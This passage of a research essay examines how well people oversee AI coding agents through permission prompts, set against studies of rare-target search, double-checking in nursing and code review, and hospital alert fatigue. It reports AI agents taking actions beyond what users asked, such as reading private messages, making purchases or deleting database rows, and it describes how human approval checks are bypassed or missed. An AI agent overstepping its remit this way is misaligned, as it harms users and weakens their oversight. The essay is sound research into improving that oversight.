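Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous prompt in a session of 50 to 100, a prevalence of 1% to 2%. That is in the range where psychologists have studied missed targets most. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, which used images somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see, misses rose from 7% to 30% as targets became rare. The researchers proposed that people who keep correctly answering "nothing there" give up each search sooner.

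In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment but gave half of the 20 participants a key for reversing their answer to the previous image. Participants looked for a tool among pictures of toys, clothes, birds and other objects, in 1,400 images.

| Images that contained a tool | Missed, no correction key | Missed with the key, before corrections | Missed with the key, after corrections |
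|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

The group without the key reproduced the original result. The group with the key made the same mistakes at first but corrected enough of them that rarity no longer had a statistically significant effect. With only ten people per group, the remaining difference between 4% and 10% could still be real. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the tool but had answered too quickly, out of a habit of pressing "absent". Later studies give less support to the idea that rarity does no harm when people can correct themselves. Wolfe and colleagues also found that penalising very fast answers left misses high, although Fleck and Mitroff replied that people may have waited before they began to search.

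If some of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command by reflex, they may likewise have noticed the mistake a second later, but the experiment recorded only the approval. Noticing late helps little if the command deletes files at once, but it might prevent most of the harm if the developer can undo the command.

Radiology studies have produced conflicting results on whether readers miss more disease when it is rare. In 2003, Gur and colleagues reported a laboratory study in which prevalence had no significant effect on how accurately readers detected disease. Fleck and Mitroff found this plausible because radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, while a typical laboratory search takes three seconds or less. Later, another team added test cases to the normal work of a breast cancer clinic, at one or two a week for nine months, so that cancers stayed rare. The researchers report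 in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, compared with 12% for a group who read all 100 cases in one session, with many cancers among them.

In that comparison, the people who read 100 cases in a row did better, which is evidence against the view that the number of items is the main problem. They may have realised that the session was a test, which would have made them more alert, but the long sitting evidently didn't cancel the benefit of frequent targets.

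Mitroff later found that rarity had a large effect in data from an airport screening game. Players looking for 78 kinds of illegal item spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those from the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Detection depended on how rare each particular kind was, so a developer might likewise refuse a familiar kind of risky deletion but approve the first command they have seen that sends a password to an outside server.

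The pooled analysis by Caruso and colleagues leaves little doubt that the effect exists in visual search. When targets were rare, people shifted towards answering "absent" by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large change, though fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. It is less clear whether the effect carries over to reviewers who never learn if they were right. Caruso and colleagues describe classification experiments in which people without feedback did the reverse, counting more borderline items as targets as targets became rarer. In a test of spotting road hazards, people were worse at detecting rare hazards only when they received feedback. Yet Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback and found the full effect. Approving commands resembles classification in some ways and search in others, so an experiment on commands would be needed to settle the question.

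Even in the worst laboratory results on visual search, people who know what they are looking for miss about 30% of targets when targets are present only 1% or 2% of the time. Anthropic's testers missed 83% when fresh. Rarity may have contributed, but it can't explain most of their misses unless it has a much stronger effect on people who don't know that they are searching. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) suggests one way this could happen. In the study, 60 people searched for targets that were present in either 10% or half of the images, and the paper attributes most misses of rare targets to attention drifting from the task. A tester who is thinking about the next programming step has more to distract them than someone whose only task is the search.

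### What happens when people get fewer requests

Every tester in the Anthropic study reviewed permission prompts in the same way. To measure the effect of the number of prompts, the company would have needed a second group that saw fewer of them, for example a fifth as many, with the same dangerous command included. Without that comparison, the study supports the claim that people who face many prompts catch little, but it doesn't show how much they would catch if they faced few.

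Experiments that change only the number of requests are rare. The closest is a comparison in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, by Ting Yan, which also tested the standing rules described earlier. Participants without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. For another group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and sent them the remaining ten, including all seven that overreached. Yan assigned people to these two groups at random.

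| | Asked about every action | Asked after automatic screening |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 |
| Overreaching actions among them | 7 | 7 |
| Average time spent on approvals | 142 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Time per request | 7.9 seconds | 12.0 seconds |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% |

The screening removed nothing that participants needed to see. It left them with fewer requests, and they spent about 50% longer on each one, but they did not block more of the overreaching actions. Their blocking rate was about six percentage points lower, a difference small enough to be chance in groups of this size.

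These results don't rule out an effect of load. Eighteen requests in a few minutes is a light load, below the 25 that Turan's imaginary reviewer handles perfectly. Participants may have spent the extra seconds because screening had removed the easy requests, leaving harder ones. Those who knew that a model was handling some actions may also have assumed that the requests they saw were more or less acceptable. Not every approval was a lapse, either. Most people in both groups let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which the task hadn't asked for but many travellers would welcome. The experiment does show that giving people fewer requests doesn't reliably improve their decisions, even if they spend more time on each, when they weren't overloaded to begin with.

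A better test would combine the strengths of the two studies. It would use real coding sessions of an hour or more, randomly assign people to see few or many prompts, put the dangerous command at a random position, and count refusals of safe commands. If the group with few prompts still detected the dangerous command about 17% of the time, the problem would lie mainly in how people understand the prompts and their role.

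### What records of ordinary use add

Outside the laboratory, users can turn approval prompts off, which Anthropic's testers apparently could not do. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, a share that was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

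When prompts multiply, detection rates miss some of the loss of oversight, because no one reviews the requests that users have silenced. The 97% approval rate for permission prompts also excludes those requests. Users probably silence the commands they consider routine, so the remaining requests should be riskier on average, which makes the high approval rate somewhat more worrying.

Users reject plans far more often than commands. Load could explain part of the difference, since plans come up for approval less often, but people may also see reviewing the two as different jobs. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that developers distinguished in interviews, without prompting, between planning together with an agent and monitoring it in real time. Developers can use a plan review to say what they want, but they have to suspect that something is wrong before they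 refuse a command in the middle of the work.

Anthropic also measured actual harm. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. The company counted harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that were at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. Such actions occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The gap appeared at every level of severity.

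These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they can differ even when two modes are equally safe. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which involved serious harm, and the safety systems flagged all 63. If those systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, the rate would be 6.3%. If they flagged 2,625 automated sessions, perhaps because blocked attempts also trigger flags, the rate would be 2.4%.

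Users also chose their own mode at the time. People working on live databases, where mistakes do more damage than in a scratch project, may prefer to approve each command, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. Manual approval could instead look better than it is if cautious people choose it, or if people who use the automated check let the agent run longer, giving it more chances to do harm. Many users had written broad rules that let commands run in manual mode without review, and the automated check sets those rules aside. Part of the gap may therefore come from manual-mode commands that nobody reviewed.

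Anthropic could remove most of these doubts by randomly assigning the mode to users who agree to it and reporting serious harm per session or per thousand commands, including in sessions its systems didn't flag.

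## Experiments and records on adding a second check

If one reviewer misses too many faults, a second person can check the same items. Some rules already require this. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires two people to verify certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them. How much a second check helps depends on how often the second reviewer catches what the first one missed.

### What two reviewers can catch

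If two reviewers each miss 30% of faults independently of each other, together they miss 30% of 30%, or 9%. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives this calculation but cautions that people who share a task are rarely this independent.

Reviewers can share a blind spot. Suppose a fifth of all dangerous commands look harmless in the permission prompt, like the setup script whose contents the developer can't see, and every reviewer misses them. A reviewer who misses 30% of dangerous commands overall then misses one in eight of the others. Two such reviewers would both miss only one in 64 of those others, but they would still miss all the hidden ones. Together they would miss about 21% of dangerous commands, instead of the 9% expected if all their misses were independent.

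Reviewers may also pay less attention because they know someone else will check. If each reviewer misses 30% of the visible dangers instead of 12.5%, the pair misses 27% of all dangers. If each misses 35% of the visible dangers, the pair catches no more than one attentive reviewer working alone.

A second reviewer helps partly by adding time. In Lijo's model of checking, two independent reviewers with three minutes each catch exactly as many faults as one reviewer with six. If the team gets no extra time, the second reviewer's time has to be taken from the first reviewer's. Splitting three minutes between two reviewers makes no difference in the model unless each of them needs a minute to work out what the command is for. In that case, using the earlier figure of 54% of faults found in one useful minute, a single reviewer has two useful minutes and catches 78%, while two reviewers have half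 a useful minute each and catch 54% between them.

### Two people watching the same system

Psychologists call it "social loafing" when people put less effort into a task because others share it. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), looked for it among 36 people who ran a simulated chemical plant. Each participant had two tasks of their own and also had to check an automated system's decisions against the readings behind them. Some checked alone, while others believed that a partner was checking the same decisions and that only the team's result counted.

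The system made 144 decisions in about 48 minutes. People working alone fully checked 112 of them on average, compared with 85 for people with a partner. Each pair covered 125 between them, which was not significantly more than one person covered alone. Two people who each checked 112 independently would have covered about 137. People working alone also checked slightly more as the session went on, while those with a partner checked slightly less. The automation never failed, so the experiment measured checking but not missed failures. Its sample of 36 people was also too small to rule out a modest gain from adding a partner.

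Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments in which the system did fail. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pairs did no better than one person. When people sharing the monitoring expected feedback on their own performance, they monitored about as well as those working alone, and the pairs found more failures.

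Two reviewers can still catch more faults than one, even if each catches 25% fewer than they would alone. If their misses are independent, the benefit disappears only when a lone reviewer would catch about 89% of faults or more. Anthropic's testers stopped just under 14% of the dangerous commands. Two such testers, each stopping a quarter fewer, would together stop about 19%, again assuming independent misses.

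Adding more people can reduce each person's reliability by enough to outweigh the benefit of the extra checks. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan in which a 15% loss of reliability for each added person eventually makes a large crew worse than a single operator. For example, if one operator catches 90% of failures and each added person lowers everyone's detection rate by 15 percentage points, two or three operators together catch about 94%, four catch 91%, and five catch 83%.

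### Checking after someone else

A second reviewer usually signs after the first, so they may already know the first one's answer. Cymek tested whether this matters in two experiments with about 120 people. Participants searched blurred images for a letter E by sharpening a small patch at a time. One image in ten contained the letter. Some participants worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair. Cymek combined their results afterwards.

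When the second inspectors couldn't see the first inspectors' marks, the inspectors didn't slacken. People working alone found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%, slightly more than the 64% expected from two independent inspectors. But the pairs spent almost twice as long on each image, and there was no comparison with one person given twice the time. The pairs also marked more places where there was no target, averaging 3.0 per session compared with 1.6 for one person.

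In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. The marks were correct for three quarters of the session and then stopped. The second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for the first inspectors. Yet after the marks stopped, the second inspectors found 34% of the targets, about the same as the 36% found by people working alone, and the two partners combined found 67%.

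Seeing the first answer may do more harm when the reviewer is busy. In an earlier pair of experiments by Cymek and Manzey, people checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Those who saw a reliable partner's ratings checked much less, although the pairs still found more defects than people working alone. A developer reviewing commands while programming is closer to that situation than to a quiet image search.

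With AI, a machine often does the first check. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in*, had 42 students look for defects in images of circuit boards. One group believed that an industrial robot had already inspected the boards, and saw the defects it had marked. The robot's marks covered 91 of the 96 defects, and the other five all appeared in the last quarter of the task. This group found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for students working alone. Both groups spent about as long on each image and uncovered about as much of it, so the researchers suspect that the first group looked without fully taking in what they saw.

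The rarity of unmarked defects could also explain the result, because the students working after the robot had seen none for three quarters of the session, while the others had been finding defects throughout. The robot and student together caught about 98% of all defects, compared with 80% for a student alone, but the 98% depends mostly on how accurate the researchers made the robot's marks.

### Double-checking medicines

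Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the drug and dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may steer the second, for example by holding up a syringe and asking whether 5 ml is right.

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2020), observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of these. Nurses completed one for about 94% of those doses, but only 36 doses (1%) got an independent check. Almost all the other checks were "primed", meaning the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. To find errors, an assessor compared each dose with the patient's records without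 knowing how the nurses had checked it.

Where the hospital required a double check, errors were about as likely with one as without. This estimate is imprecise, partly because only 231 of these doses had no check or an incomplete one, and it is compatible with double-checking lowering the odds of an error by a third or raising them by a fifth. The other 1,577 doses didn't require a double check, but nurses chose to double-check 416 of them, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those. The difference between the two estimates could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that voluntary checks work better than required ones. Nurses who ask for a check they don't need may also be more careful in general. Each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per thousand doses.

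*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes children's wards where two registered nurses had to sign for each medicine. Primed checks emerged as a way to satisfy this rule, and the observers call the process "performative at best". Nurses lacked the time and colleagues for independent checks, and some thought it pointless to repeat a check on a familiar medicine. One said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That was probably true of most such doses, so a real change would be easy to miss.

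*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) is a randomised trial of independent second checks in which 82 nurses gave medicines in two-hour simulations with planted errors. The last column of the table shows what two nurses would catch if each nurse's misses were unrelated to the other's.

| | One nurse | Two nurses checking independently | Two nurses with unrelated misses |
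|---|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% | 89% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 93% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86% |

Adding a second nurse produced about half the gain that the simple calculation predicts. The gain was close to the prediction for experienced nurses, but there was none for less experienced ones. The less experienced nurses caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers, which suggests that they relied on the second. Double-checking took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines. The nurses had 640 chances to catch an error in 1,160 doses, probably far more than on a ward, so detection rates may be lower in everyday work.

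*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), an earlier simulation, also found that two nurses identified more errors than one. The evidence from real wards is weaker. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to say that double-checking works better than single-checking.

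Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and list interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of an available second nurse among the reasons nurses don't follow double-checking rules. They also point out that a record of a second check doesn't show that the check was independent, so a hospital can't tell from signatures alone how much protection it is getting.

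### More reviewers for the same code

In the 1990s, a typical software release for one Lucent Technologies telephone switch needed about 1,500 code inspections, each by four or more people. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, tested whether so many reviewers were necessary. They worked with a Lucent team that was writing a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form computers can run. Over 18 months, they randomly assigned a form of inspection to each of 88 pieces of code, which averaged about 300 lines. They drew most of the reviewers at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers.

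Each team had one, two or four reviewers. Some code went to two teams, and in some of those cases the author had to repair the defects the first team found before the second team started. The table shows the number of inspections of each kind.

| Reviewers per team | One team | Two teams, no repair between them | Two teams, repair between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 18 | 5 |
| 2 | 26 | 15 | 4 |
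| 4 | 13 | – | – |

Porter and colleagues conclude that these choices did not significantly affect how well reviewers detected defects, but in their detailed results, a single reviewer found fewer defects per thousand lines than a team of two or four. Going from two to four reviewers took more working hours and brought no measurable improvement. Two teams of two found no more defects than one team of two.

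The reviewers rarely found the same defects, so teams of four should have found about twice as many as teams of two. The teams of four dismissed more suspected defects at their meetings, and Porter and colleagues think some of those may have been real. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a benefit from the larger teams.

The researchers ran simulations to estimate the experiment's statistical power, meaning its chance of detecting a real difference, and concluded that five inspections of each kind could reliably reveal a difference of 7.5 percentage points in the detection rate. That conclusion is optimistic because they counted a difference as detectable if more than half of the simulated experiments found it at a 10% significance level, whereas researchers usually aim for at least 80% at a 5% level. The simulations also assumed 53 to 107 defects per thousand lines. The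 real reviewers found a median of 12, so either the code had far fewer defects or the reviewers missed most of them. Nobody knew the true number, so a team that found few defects may have had good code. The result is therefore weak evidence that a third and fourth reviewer add nothing.

When two teams of two inspected the same code with repairs in between, the process took a median of 20 working days, about twice as long as the other forms of inspection. The researchers dropped this form after only four inspections, partly because the programmers felt they were doing the work twice. Programmers could normally leave repairs for a quiet period, but here they had to finish them before the second team could start.

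Porter and colleagues say that better methods of finding defects might help more than extra reviewers. Only 18% of the issues that teams recorded were real defects, while 60% concerned readability or coding style and 22% led to no change. An automatic tool could handle many of the style issues, leaving reviewers more time for the defects.

### Sending a request to a group

Evidence from Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, seems at first to favour involving more people. A developer there can ask a particular colleague to review a change, or send the request to a group, where any member may take it. *Group versus Individual Review Requests* (Kucera, Feitosa and colleagues, 2026) analysed 66,318 changes to see which later caused a regression, meaning that something that had worked before stopped working. The odds of a regression were 30% lower for changes sent only to groups than for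 those sent only to individuals. If 28% of the changes sent to individuals caused a regression, for example, the figure for groups would be about 21%. Approval took almost the same time either way.

But a group request, unlike a compulsory second signature, doesn't add a second check. Changes received an average of 1.16 completed reviews under both arrangements, so one person usually did the whole review. A group request can also reduce the load on the busiest reviewers, because a colleague with more time can take it. Senior developers at Mozilla told Kucera and colleagues that they use group requests partly for this reason, and a 2015 study of Mozilla had linked reviewers' workload to the quality of their reviews. Kucera and colleagues did not measure whether group requests spread the work more evenly.

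The lower odds are also only an association, because nobody assigned changes to groups or individuals at random. Automatic rules assign groups to review changes to certain files, and Mozilla advises newcomers to ask their mentors for a review. The analysis adjusts for the size of the change, the team, the author's experience and other factors, but it can't adjust for everything an author knows. For example, an author worried about a change may send it to a trusted expert, which would make individual reviews look worse than they are. Kucera and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people who volunteer for a review are better suited to it than those the author picks, but they haven't tested this.

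Their analysis also includes the number of reviewers on each change, which is more directly relevant to second checks. After the same adjustments, changes with more reviewers were no less likely to cause a regression, and they took longer to approve. Developers may ask for more reviewers when a change is risky, so this doesn't prove that additional reviewers are useless either.

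## Hospital alerts and patent examination

Most of the experiments described so far lasted minutes or hours, and the participants knew they were in a study. Hospitals and patent offices record how people review in their ordinary work, often over years. These records show how reviewers respond when they get more warnings or have less time, although hospitals seldom know whether a particular response was right.

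### Reminders in primary care

Electronic health record software may remind a clinician who opens a patient's record that a vaccine or test is due, and may warn of an allergy or an interaction with another drug when the clinician orders a drug. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined how 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York City responded to these alerts. Between January 2010 and June 2013, they received about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders, either by clicking "accept" or by opening the suggested set of orders.

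Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for clinicians' low acceptance of reminders. Clinicians may be too overloaded to pick out the useful reminders, or they may become desensitised to a reminder they have seen many times. To test for overload, the researchers compared clinicians above and below the median on several kinds of load.

| Kind of load | Reminders accepted by clinicians below the median | Reminders accepted by clinicians above the median |
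|---|---|---|
| Patients per year | 21.7% | 20.7% |
| Visits per year | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Reminders per visit | 26.7% | 15.8% |
| Share of reminders that were repeats | 25.4% | 17.0% |

A reminder counted as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it about the same patient that year. After adjustment for other differences between clinicians, each additional reminder per visit was associated with 30% lower acceptance, and each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats was associated with 10% lower acceptance. The number of visits was not measurably associated with acceptance.

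Suppose one clinician has 2,000 visits a year with two reminders each, and another has 1,000 visits with four reminders each. Both receive 4,000 reminders, but by this estimate the second clinician accepts about half as large a share. Acceptance depended on how many reminders came per visit and how often they repeated, rather than on how many patients the clinician saw.

An extra reminder could reduce the total number of reminders that clinicians accept. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If that rises to 4.2 and the acceptance rate falls by 30%, the clinician accepts about 8% fewer reminders per visit. The total falls if the acceptance rate drops by more than about 24%. The margin of error around the 30% estimate runs from 18% to 40%, so the total could also rise slightly.

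These figures compare different clinicians, and ignoring reminders may be a cause of getting more of them rather than a result. If an ignored reminder comes back at the next visit, clinicians who ignore reminders will see more repeats and more reminders per visit. Clinicians overrode 88% of repeated reminders when they had overridden the first one, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. This may be habit, or the original reason may still apply, since a patient who refused a vaccine in October may well refuse it in November. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which fits poorly with overload. Ancker and colleagues suspect that this reflects something about the patients, such as how many drugs they take.

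Ancker and colleagues found no effect of workload, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a part-time clinician may have few visits a year and still rush through each one. The study had no data on time pressure or interruptions, so it couldn't test whether clinicians respond worse to alerts when they have less time per patient.

To test for desensitisation, the researchers followed six reminders that the clinics introduced during the study. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a reminder about flu vaccines for patients over 65, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. The phone users in the experiment by Vance and colleagues, by contrast, became less careful within three weeks. The clinicians were already receiving more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have grown used to them in general before the new ones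 appeared. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which clinicians' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

Some reminders existed to satisfy Meaningful Use, a federal programme that paid for the adoption of electronic records. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* puts the spending at tens of billions of dollars. One reminder in the New York clinics asked clinicians to classify a patient's asthma more precisely because the programme's quality measures required it. This outside requirement added to the clinicians' load, and if the 30% estimate reflects cause and effect, such a reminder also lowers acceptance of the others that appear with it. However, Ancker and colleagues don't report acceptance separately for these reminders, so their data can't show whether clinicians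 neglected a vaccine reminder because of one about paperwork.

Clinicians elsewhere have complained about similar alerts. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports a hospital survey in which physicians considered 35 types of alert. The second most disliked was a notice that the hospital will receive less money for a prescription with many drugs, under a government policy meant to discourage overprescribing.

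### When an override is right

The typical clinician in the New York study received about 1,000 drug alerts a year and accepted almost none of them. Overall acceptance was below 1%. More alerts could hardly lower a rate that low, so the clearest results come from the reminders.

Most warnings about drug interactions concern patients who will come to no harm, which makes such a low rate less alarming than it looks. *Drug drug interactions and actual harm to hospitalized patients* (2024) examined 1,186 admissions to three Australian hospitals whose systems didn't show interaction alerts. Seventy per cent of the patients received at least one pair of drugs that could interact, but only 11 patients, or 0.9%, were harmed by an interaction. The researchers counted 15,860 potential interactions, so a system that warned about every one would have produced more than 1,400 warnings for each patient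 harmed. Some of the other patients may have escaped harm only because staff were monitoring them, which a good response to a warning would also involve.

Studies that judge individual overrides differ widely on how many are mistakes. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs* covers primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant alerts. Clinicians there accepted 40% of the rest. Evaluators judged 68% of 496 sampled overrides appropriate, although the sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. Pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. Half of the alerts came from a single combination of blood thinners.

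Clinicians who override a warning can also have taken it seriously. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of interaction alerts. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) and that they would adjust the dose as recommended (27%). Some may have picked the quickest option on the list, but those who meant what they selected were following the advice.

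So an override rate, like the 97% approval rate for coding agents, doesn't show how many dangerous items got through. Later writers sometimes overlook this. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites Ancker and colleagues as evidence of a "dangerous cycle" in which more alerts make patients less safe. But Ancker and colleagues counted clicks and didn't measure attention or harm, and they warn that reducing overrides might not reduce the inappropriate ones.

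### The number of alerts and the meaning of alert fatigue

Several other studies have found no link between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians override. Ancker and colleagues mention an influential review in which override rates ranged from 49% to 96% but showed no relationship to the volume of alerts across studies. A later comparison by Bryant and colleagues also found no link.

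*The Effects of Medication Alerts on Prescriber Response in a Pediatric Hospital* (Dexheimer, Kirkendall and colleagues, 2017) analysed 562,799 alerts that 4,575 staff at a children's hospital in Cincinnati received over two years, and measured how often the person changed or cancelled the order. The response rate was highest, at 38%, among people who received 49 alerts in a day, although the researchers had expected prescribers to respond less on days with more alerts. The rate peaked at 22 alerts a day for dose warnings and at 60 for drug interaction warnings.

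Dexheimer and colleagues call the figure of 49 alerts a day "curious and unexpected", and a hospital would be wrong to use it as a target. They didn't adjust it for differences between prescribers or randomly assign how many alerts each prescriber received. Prescribers who got 49 alerts a day may work in specialties where the warnings are more useful, or may rely on the software more.

The result needn't contradict the New York study, because the two measured different things. Dexheimer and colleagues counted alerts per day, and the median ordering session at their hospital produced just one alert. Forty-nine alerts spread over a day may be easier to deal with than five at once. Prescribers in Cincinnati also responded least at about seven in the morning. Dexheimer and colleagues point out that staff write many orders in batches during morning rounds, under time pressure. This may explain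 the low response at that hour.

Part of the disagreement comes from the term "alert fatigue". Ray, Wilson and colleagues looked for a usable definition in 22 systematic reviews (*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, 2026). Only one review had a rule for deciding when alert fatigue was present, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy, which makes the claim that more alerts cause fatigue true by definition. Ten reviews reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate.

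A study of alert fatigue can reach opposite conclusions depending on whether it measures overrides or missed useful alerts. Suppose a hospital's software shows 100 useful alerts a week and clinicians accept 40 of them. The hospital then adds 100 pointless alerts, and clinicians accept only the same 40. Their override rate has risen from 60% to 80%. A researcher who equates overrides with fatigue would find a serious problem, even though clinicians miss no more useful alerts than before.

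Ray and colleagues propose a stricter test for alert fatigue. It requires a lasting fall in the rate of *appropriate* responses from an established baseline, after other causes have been ruled out. They also suggest comparing types of alert, because a fatigued clinician should override all types at similar rates, whereas one who overrides some types much more than others may be judging their relevance. They say the proposal still needs to be validated. The test would also take a lot of work because someone has to judge the responses one by one, which Ancker and colleagues said wasn't feasible for their data of more than a million alerts.

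### What happened when hospitals removed alerts

If too many alerts make clinicians careless, removing the least useful ones should improve the response to those that remain. In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore switched off its ordering system's alerts for "intermediate" drug interactions and kept those for "severe" ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after.

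The share of medication orders that triggered an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. Prescribers cancelled 7.4% of the orders with an alert, up from 5.3%, a relative increase of about 40%, but they still overrode more than nine in ten. The total number of cancelled orders fell from roughly 3,280 to 2,910 because there were far fewer alerts. Nobody measured whether the cancellations that no longer happened would have protected patients.

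The researchers also looked separately at orders that triggered only one alert, where they could tell what the prescriber was responding to.

| Type of alert | Accepted before the change | Accepted after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Duplicate order | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Drug allergy | 21.4% | 17.9% |

In the first row, the earlier figure covers both intermediate and severe interaction alerts, while the later one covers only severe alerts. The increase therefore may not mean that prescribers paid more attention. If they had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and about 1.5% of intermediate ones, the average would have risen by the same amount without any change in behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that comparing severe alerts alone might have shown no difference.

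The other two rows are a better test, because the hospital changed nothing about duplicate or allergy alerts. If removing thousands of interaction alerts had freed up attention, prescribers should have accepted these alerts more often too. They accepted duplicate alerts at the same rate as before and allergy alerts less often. This comparison is also imperfect, because some orders that used to trigger both an intermediate alert and an allergy alert now triggered only the allergy alert, so the orders in the table were not entirely comparable before and after. Before the change, prescribers had also accepted allergy alerts about ten times as often as interaction alerts, which suggests, by Ray and colleagues' reasoning, that they were distinguishing between types of alert.

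Earlier attempts to reduce alerts had mixed results. The Baltimore paper mentions two hospitals where removing alerts left the acceptance rate unchanged. Ancker and colleagues mention another where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts, though a change in the mix of alerts could also explain the drop.

When alerts increase, a change in the mix of alerts can also be mistaken for fatigue. *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system* describes an emergency department that switched to a different database of drug warnings. The share of orders with an alert rose from 12.6% to 14.1%, and overrides rose from 60.8% to 67.4%. But the new database warned about different drugs. Alerts for one common antibiotic rose from 1.8% of orders to 12.9%, while those for a common painkiller fell from 62% to 8%. Staff may have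 overridden more alerts because the warnings were different, not because they were fatigued.

The strongest evidence for removing alerts comes from a randomised trial in nine intensive care units, published in The Lancet in 2024. When the system warned only about drug combinations that were high-risk in intensive care, staff gave patients 12% fewer of those combinations, as AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs* reports. This outcome is more informative than an acceptance rate because it counts the drugs that patients received and covers the same dangerous combinations with and without the extra alerts. However, it does not count injuries, and most patients who receive a risky combination come to no harm.

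Few studies focus on harm to patients. *How intervention studies measure the effectiveness of medication safety-related clinical decision support*, a review covering primary and long-term care, lists only five studies whose main outcome concerned harm, such as injuries or unplanned hospital admissions. Even when hospitals record safety problems, the numbers can be hard to interpret. The People's Pharmacy describes a hospital that refined 47% of its interaction alerts and recorded two patient safety events during the study. Without a count from a similar period before the change, it is impossible to tell whether two events was more or fewer than usual.

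Adding an alert can also work. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* describes a clinic system that had been running an alert about antibiotics for sinus infections silently, then made it interrupt prescribers. The share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%, and prescribers took a median of seven seconds to deal with the alert. It appeared while prescribers were making the decision and addressed a common mistake they could easily correct. The study didn't measure whether prescribers paid less attention to other alerts as a result.

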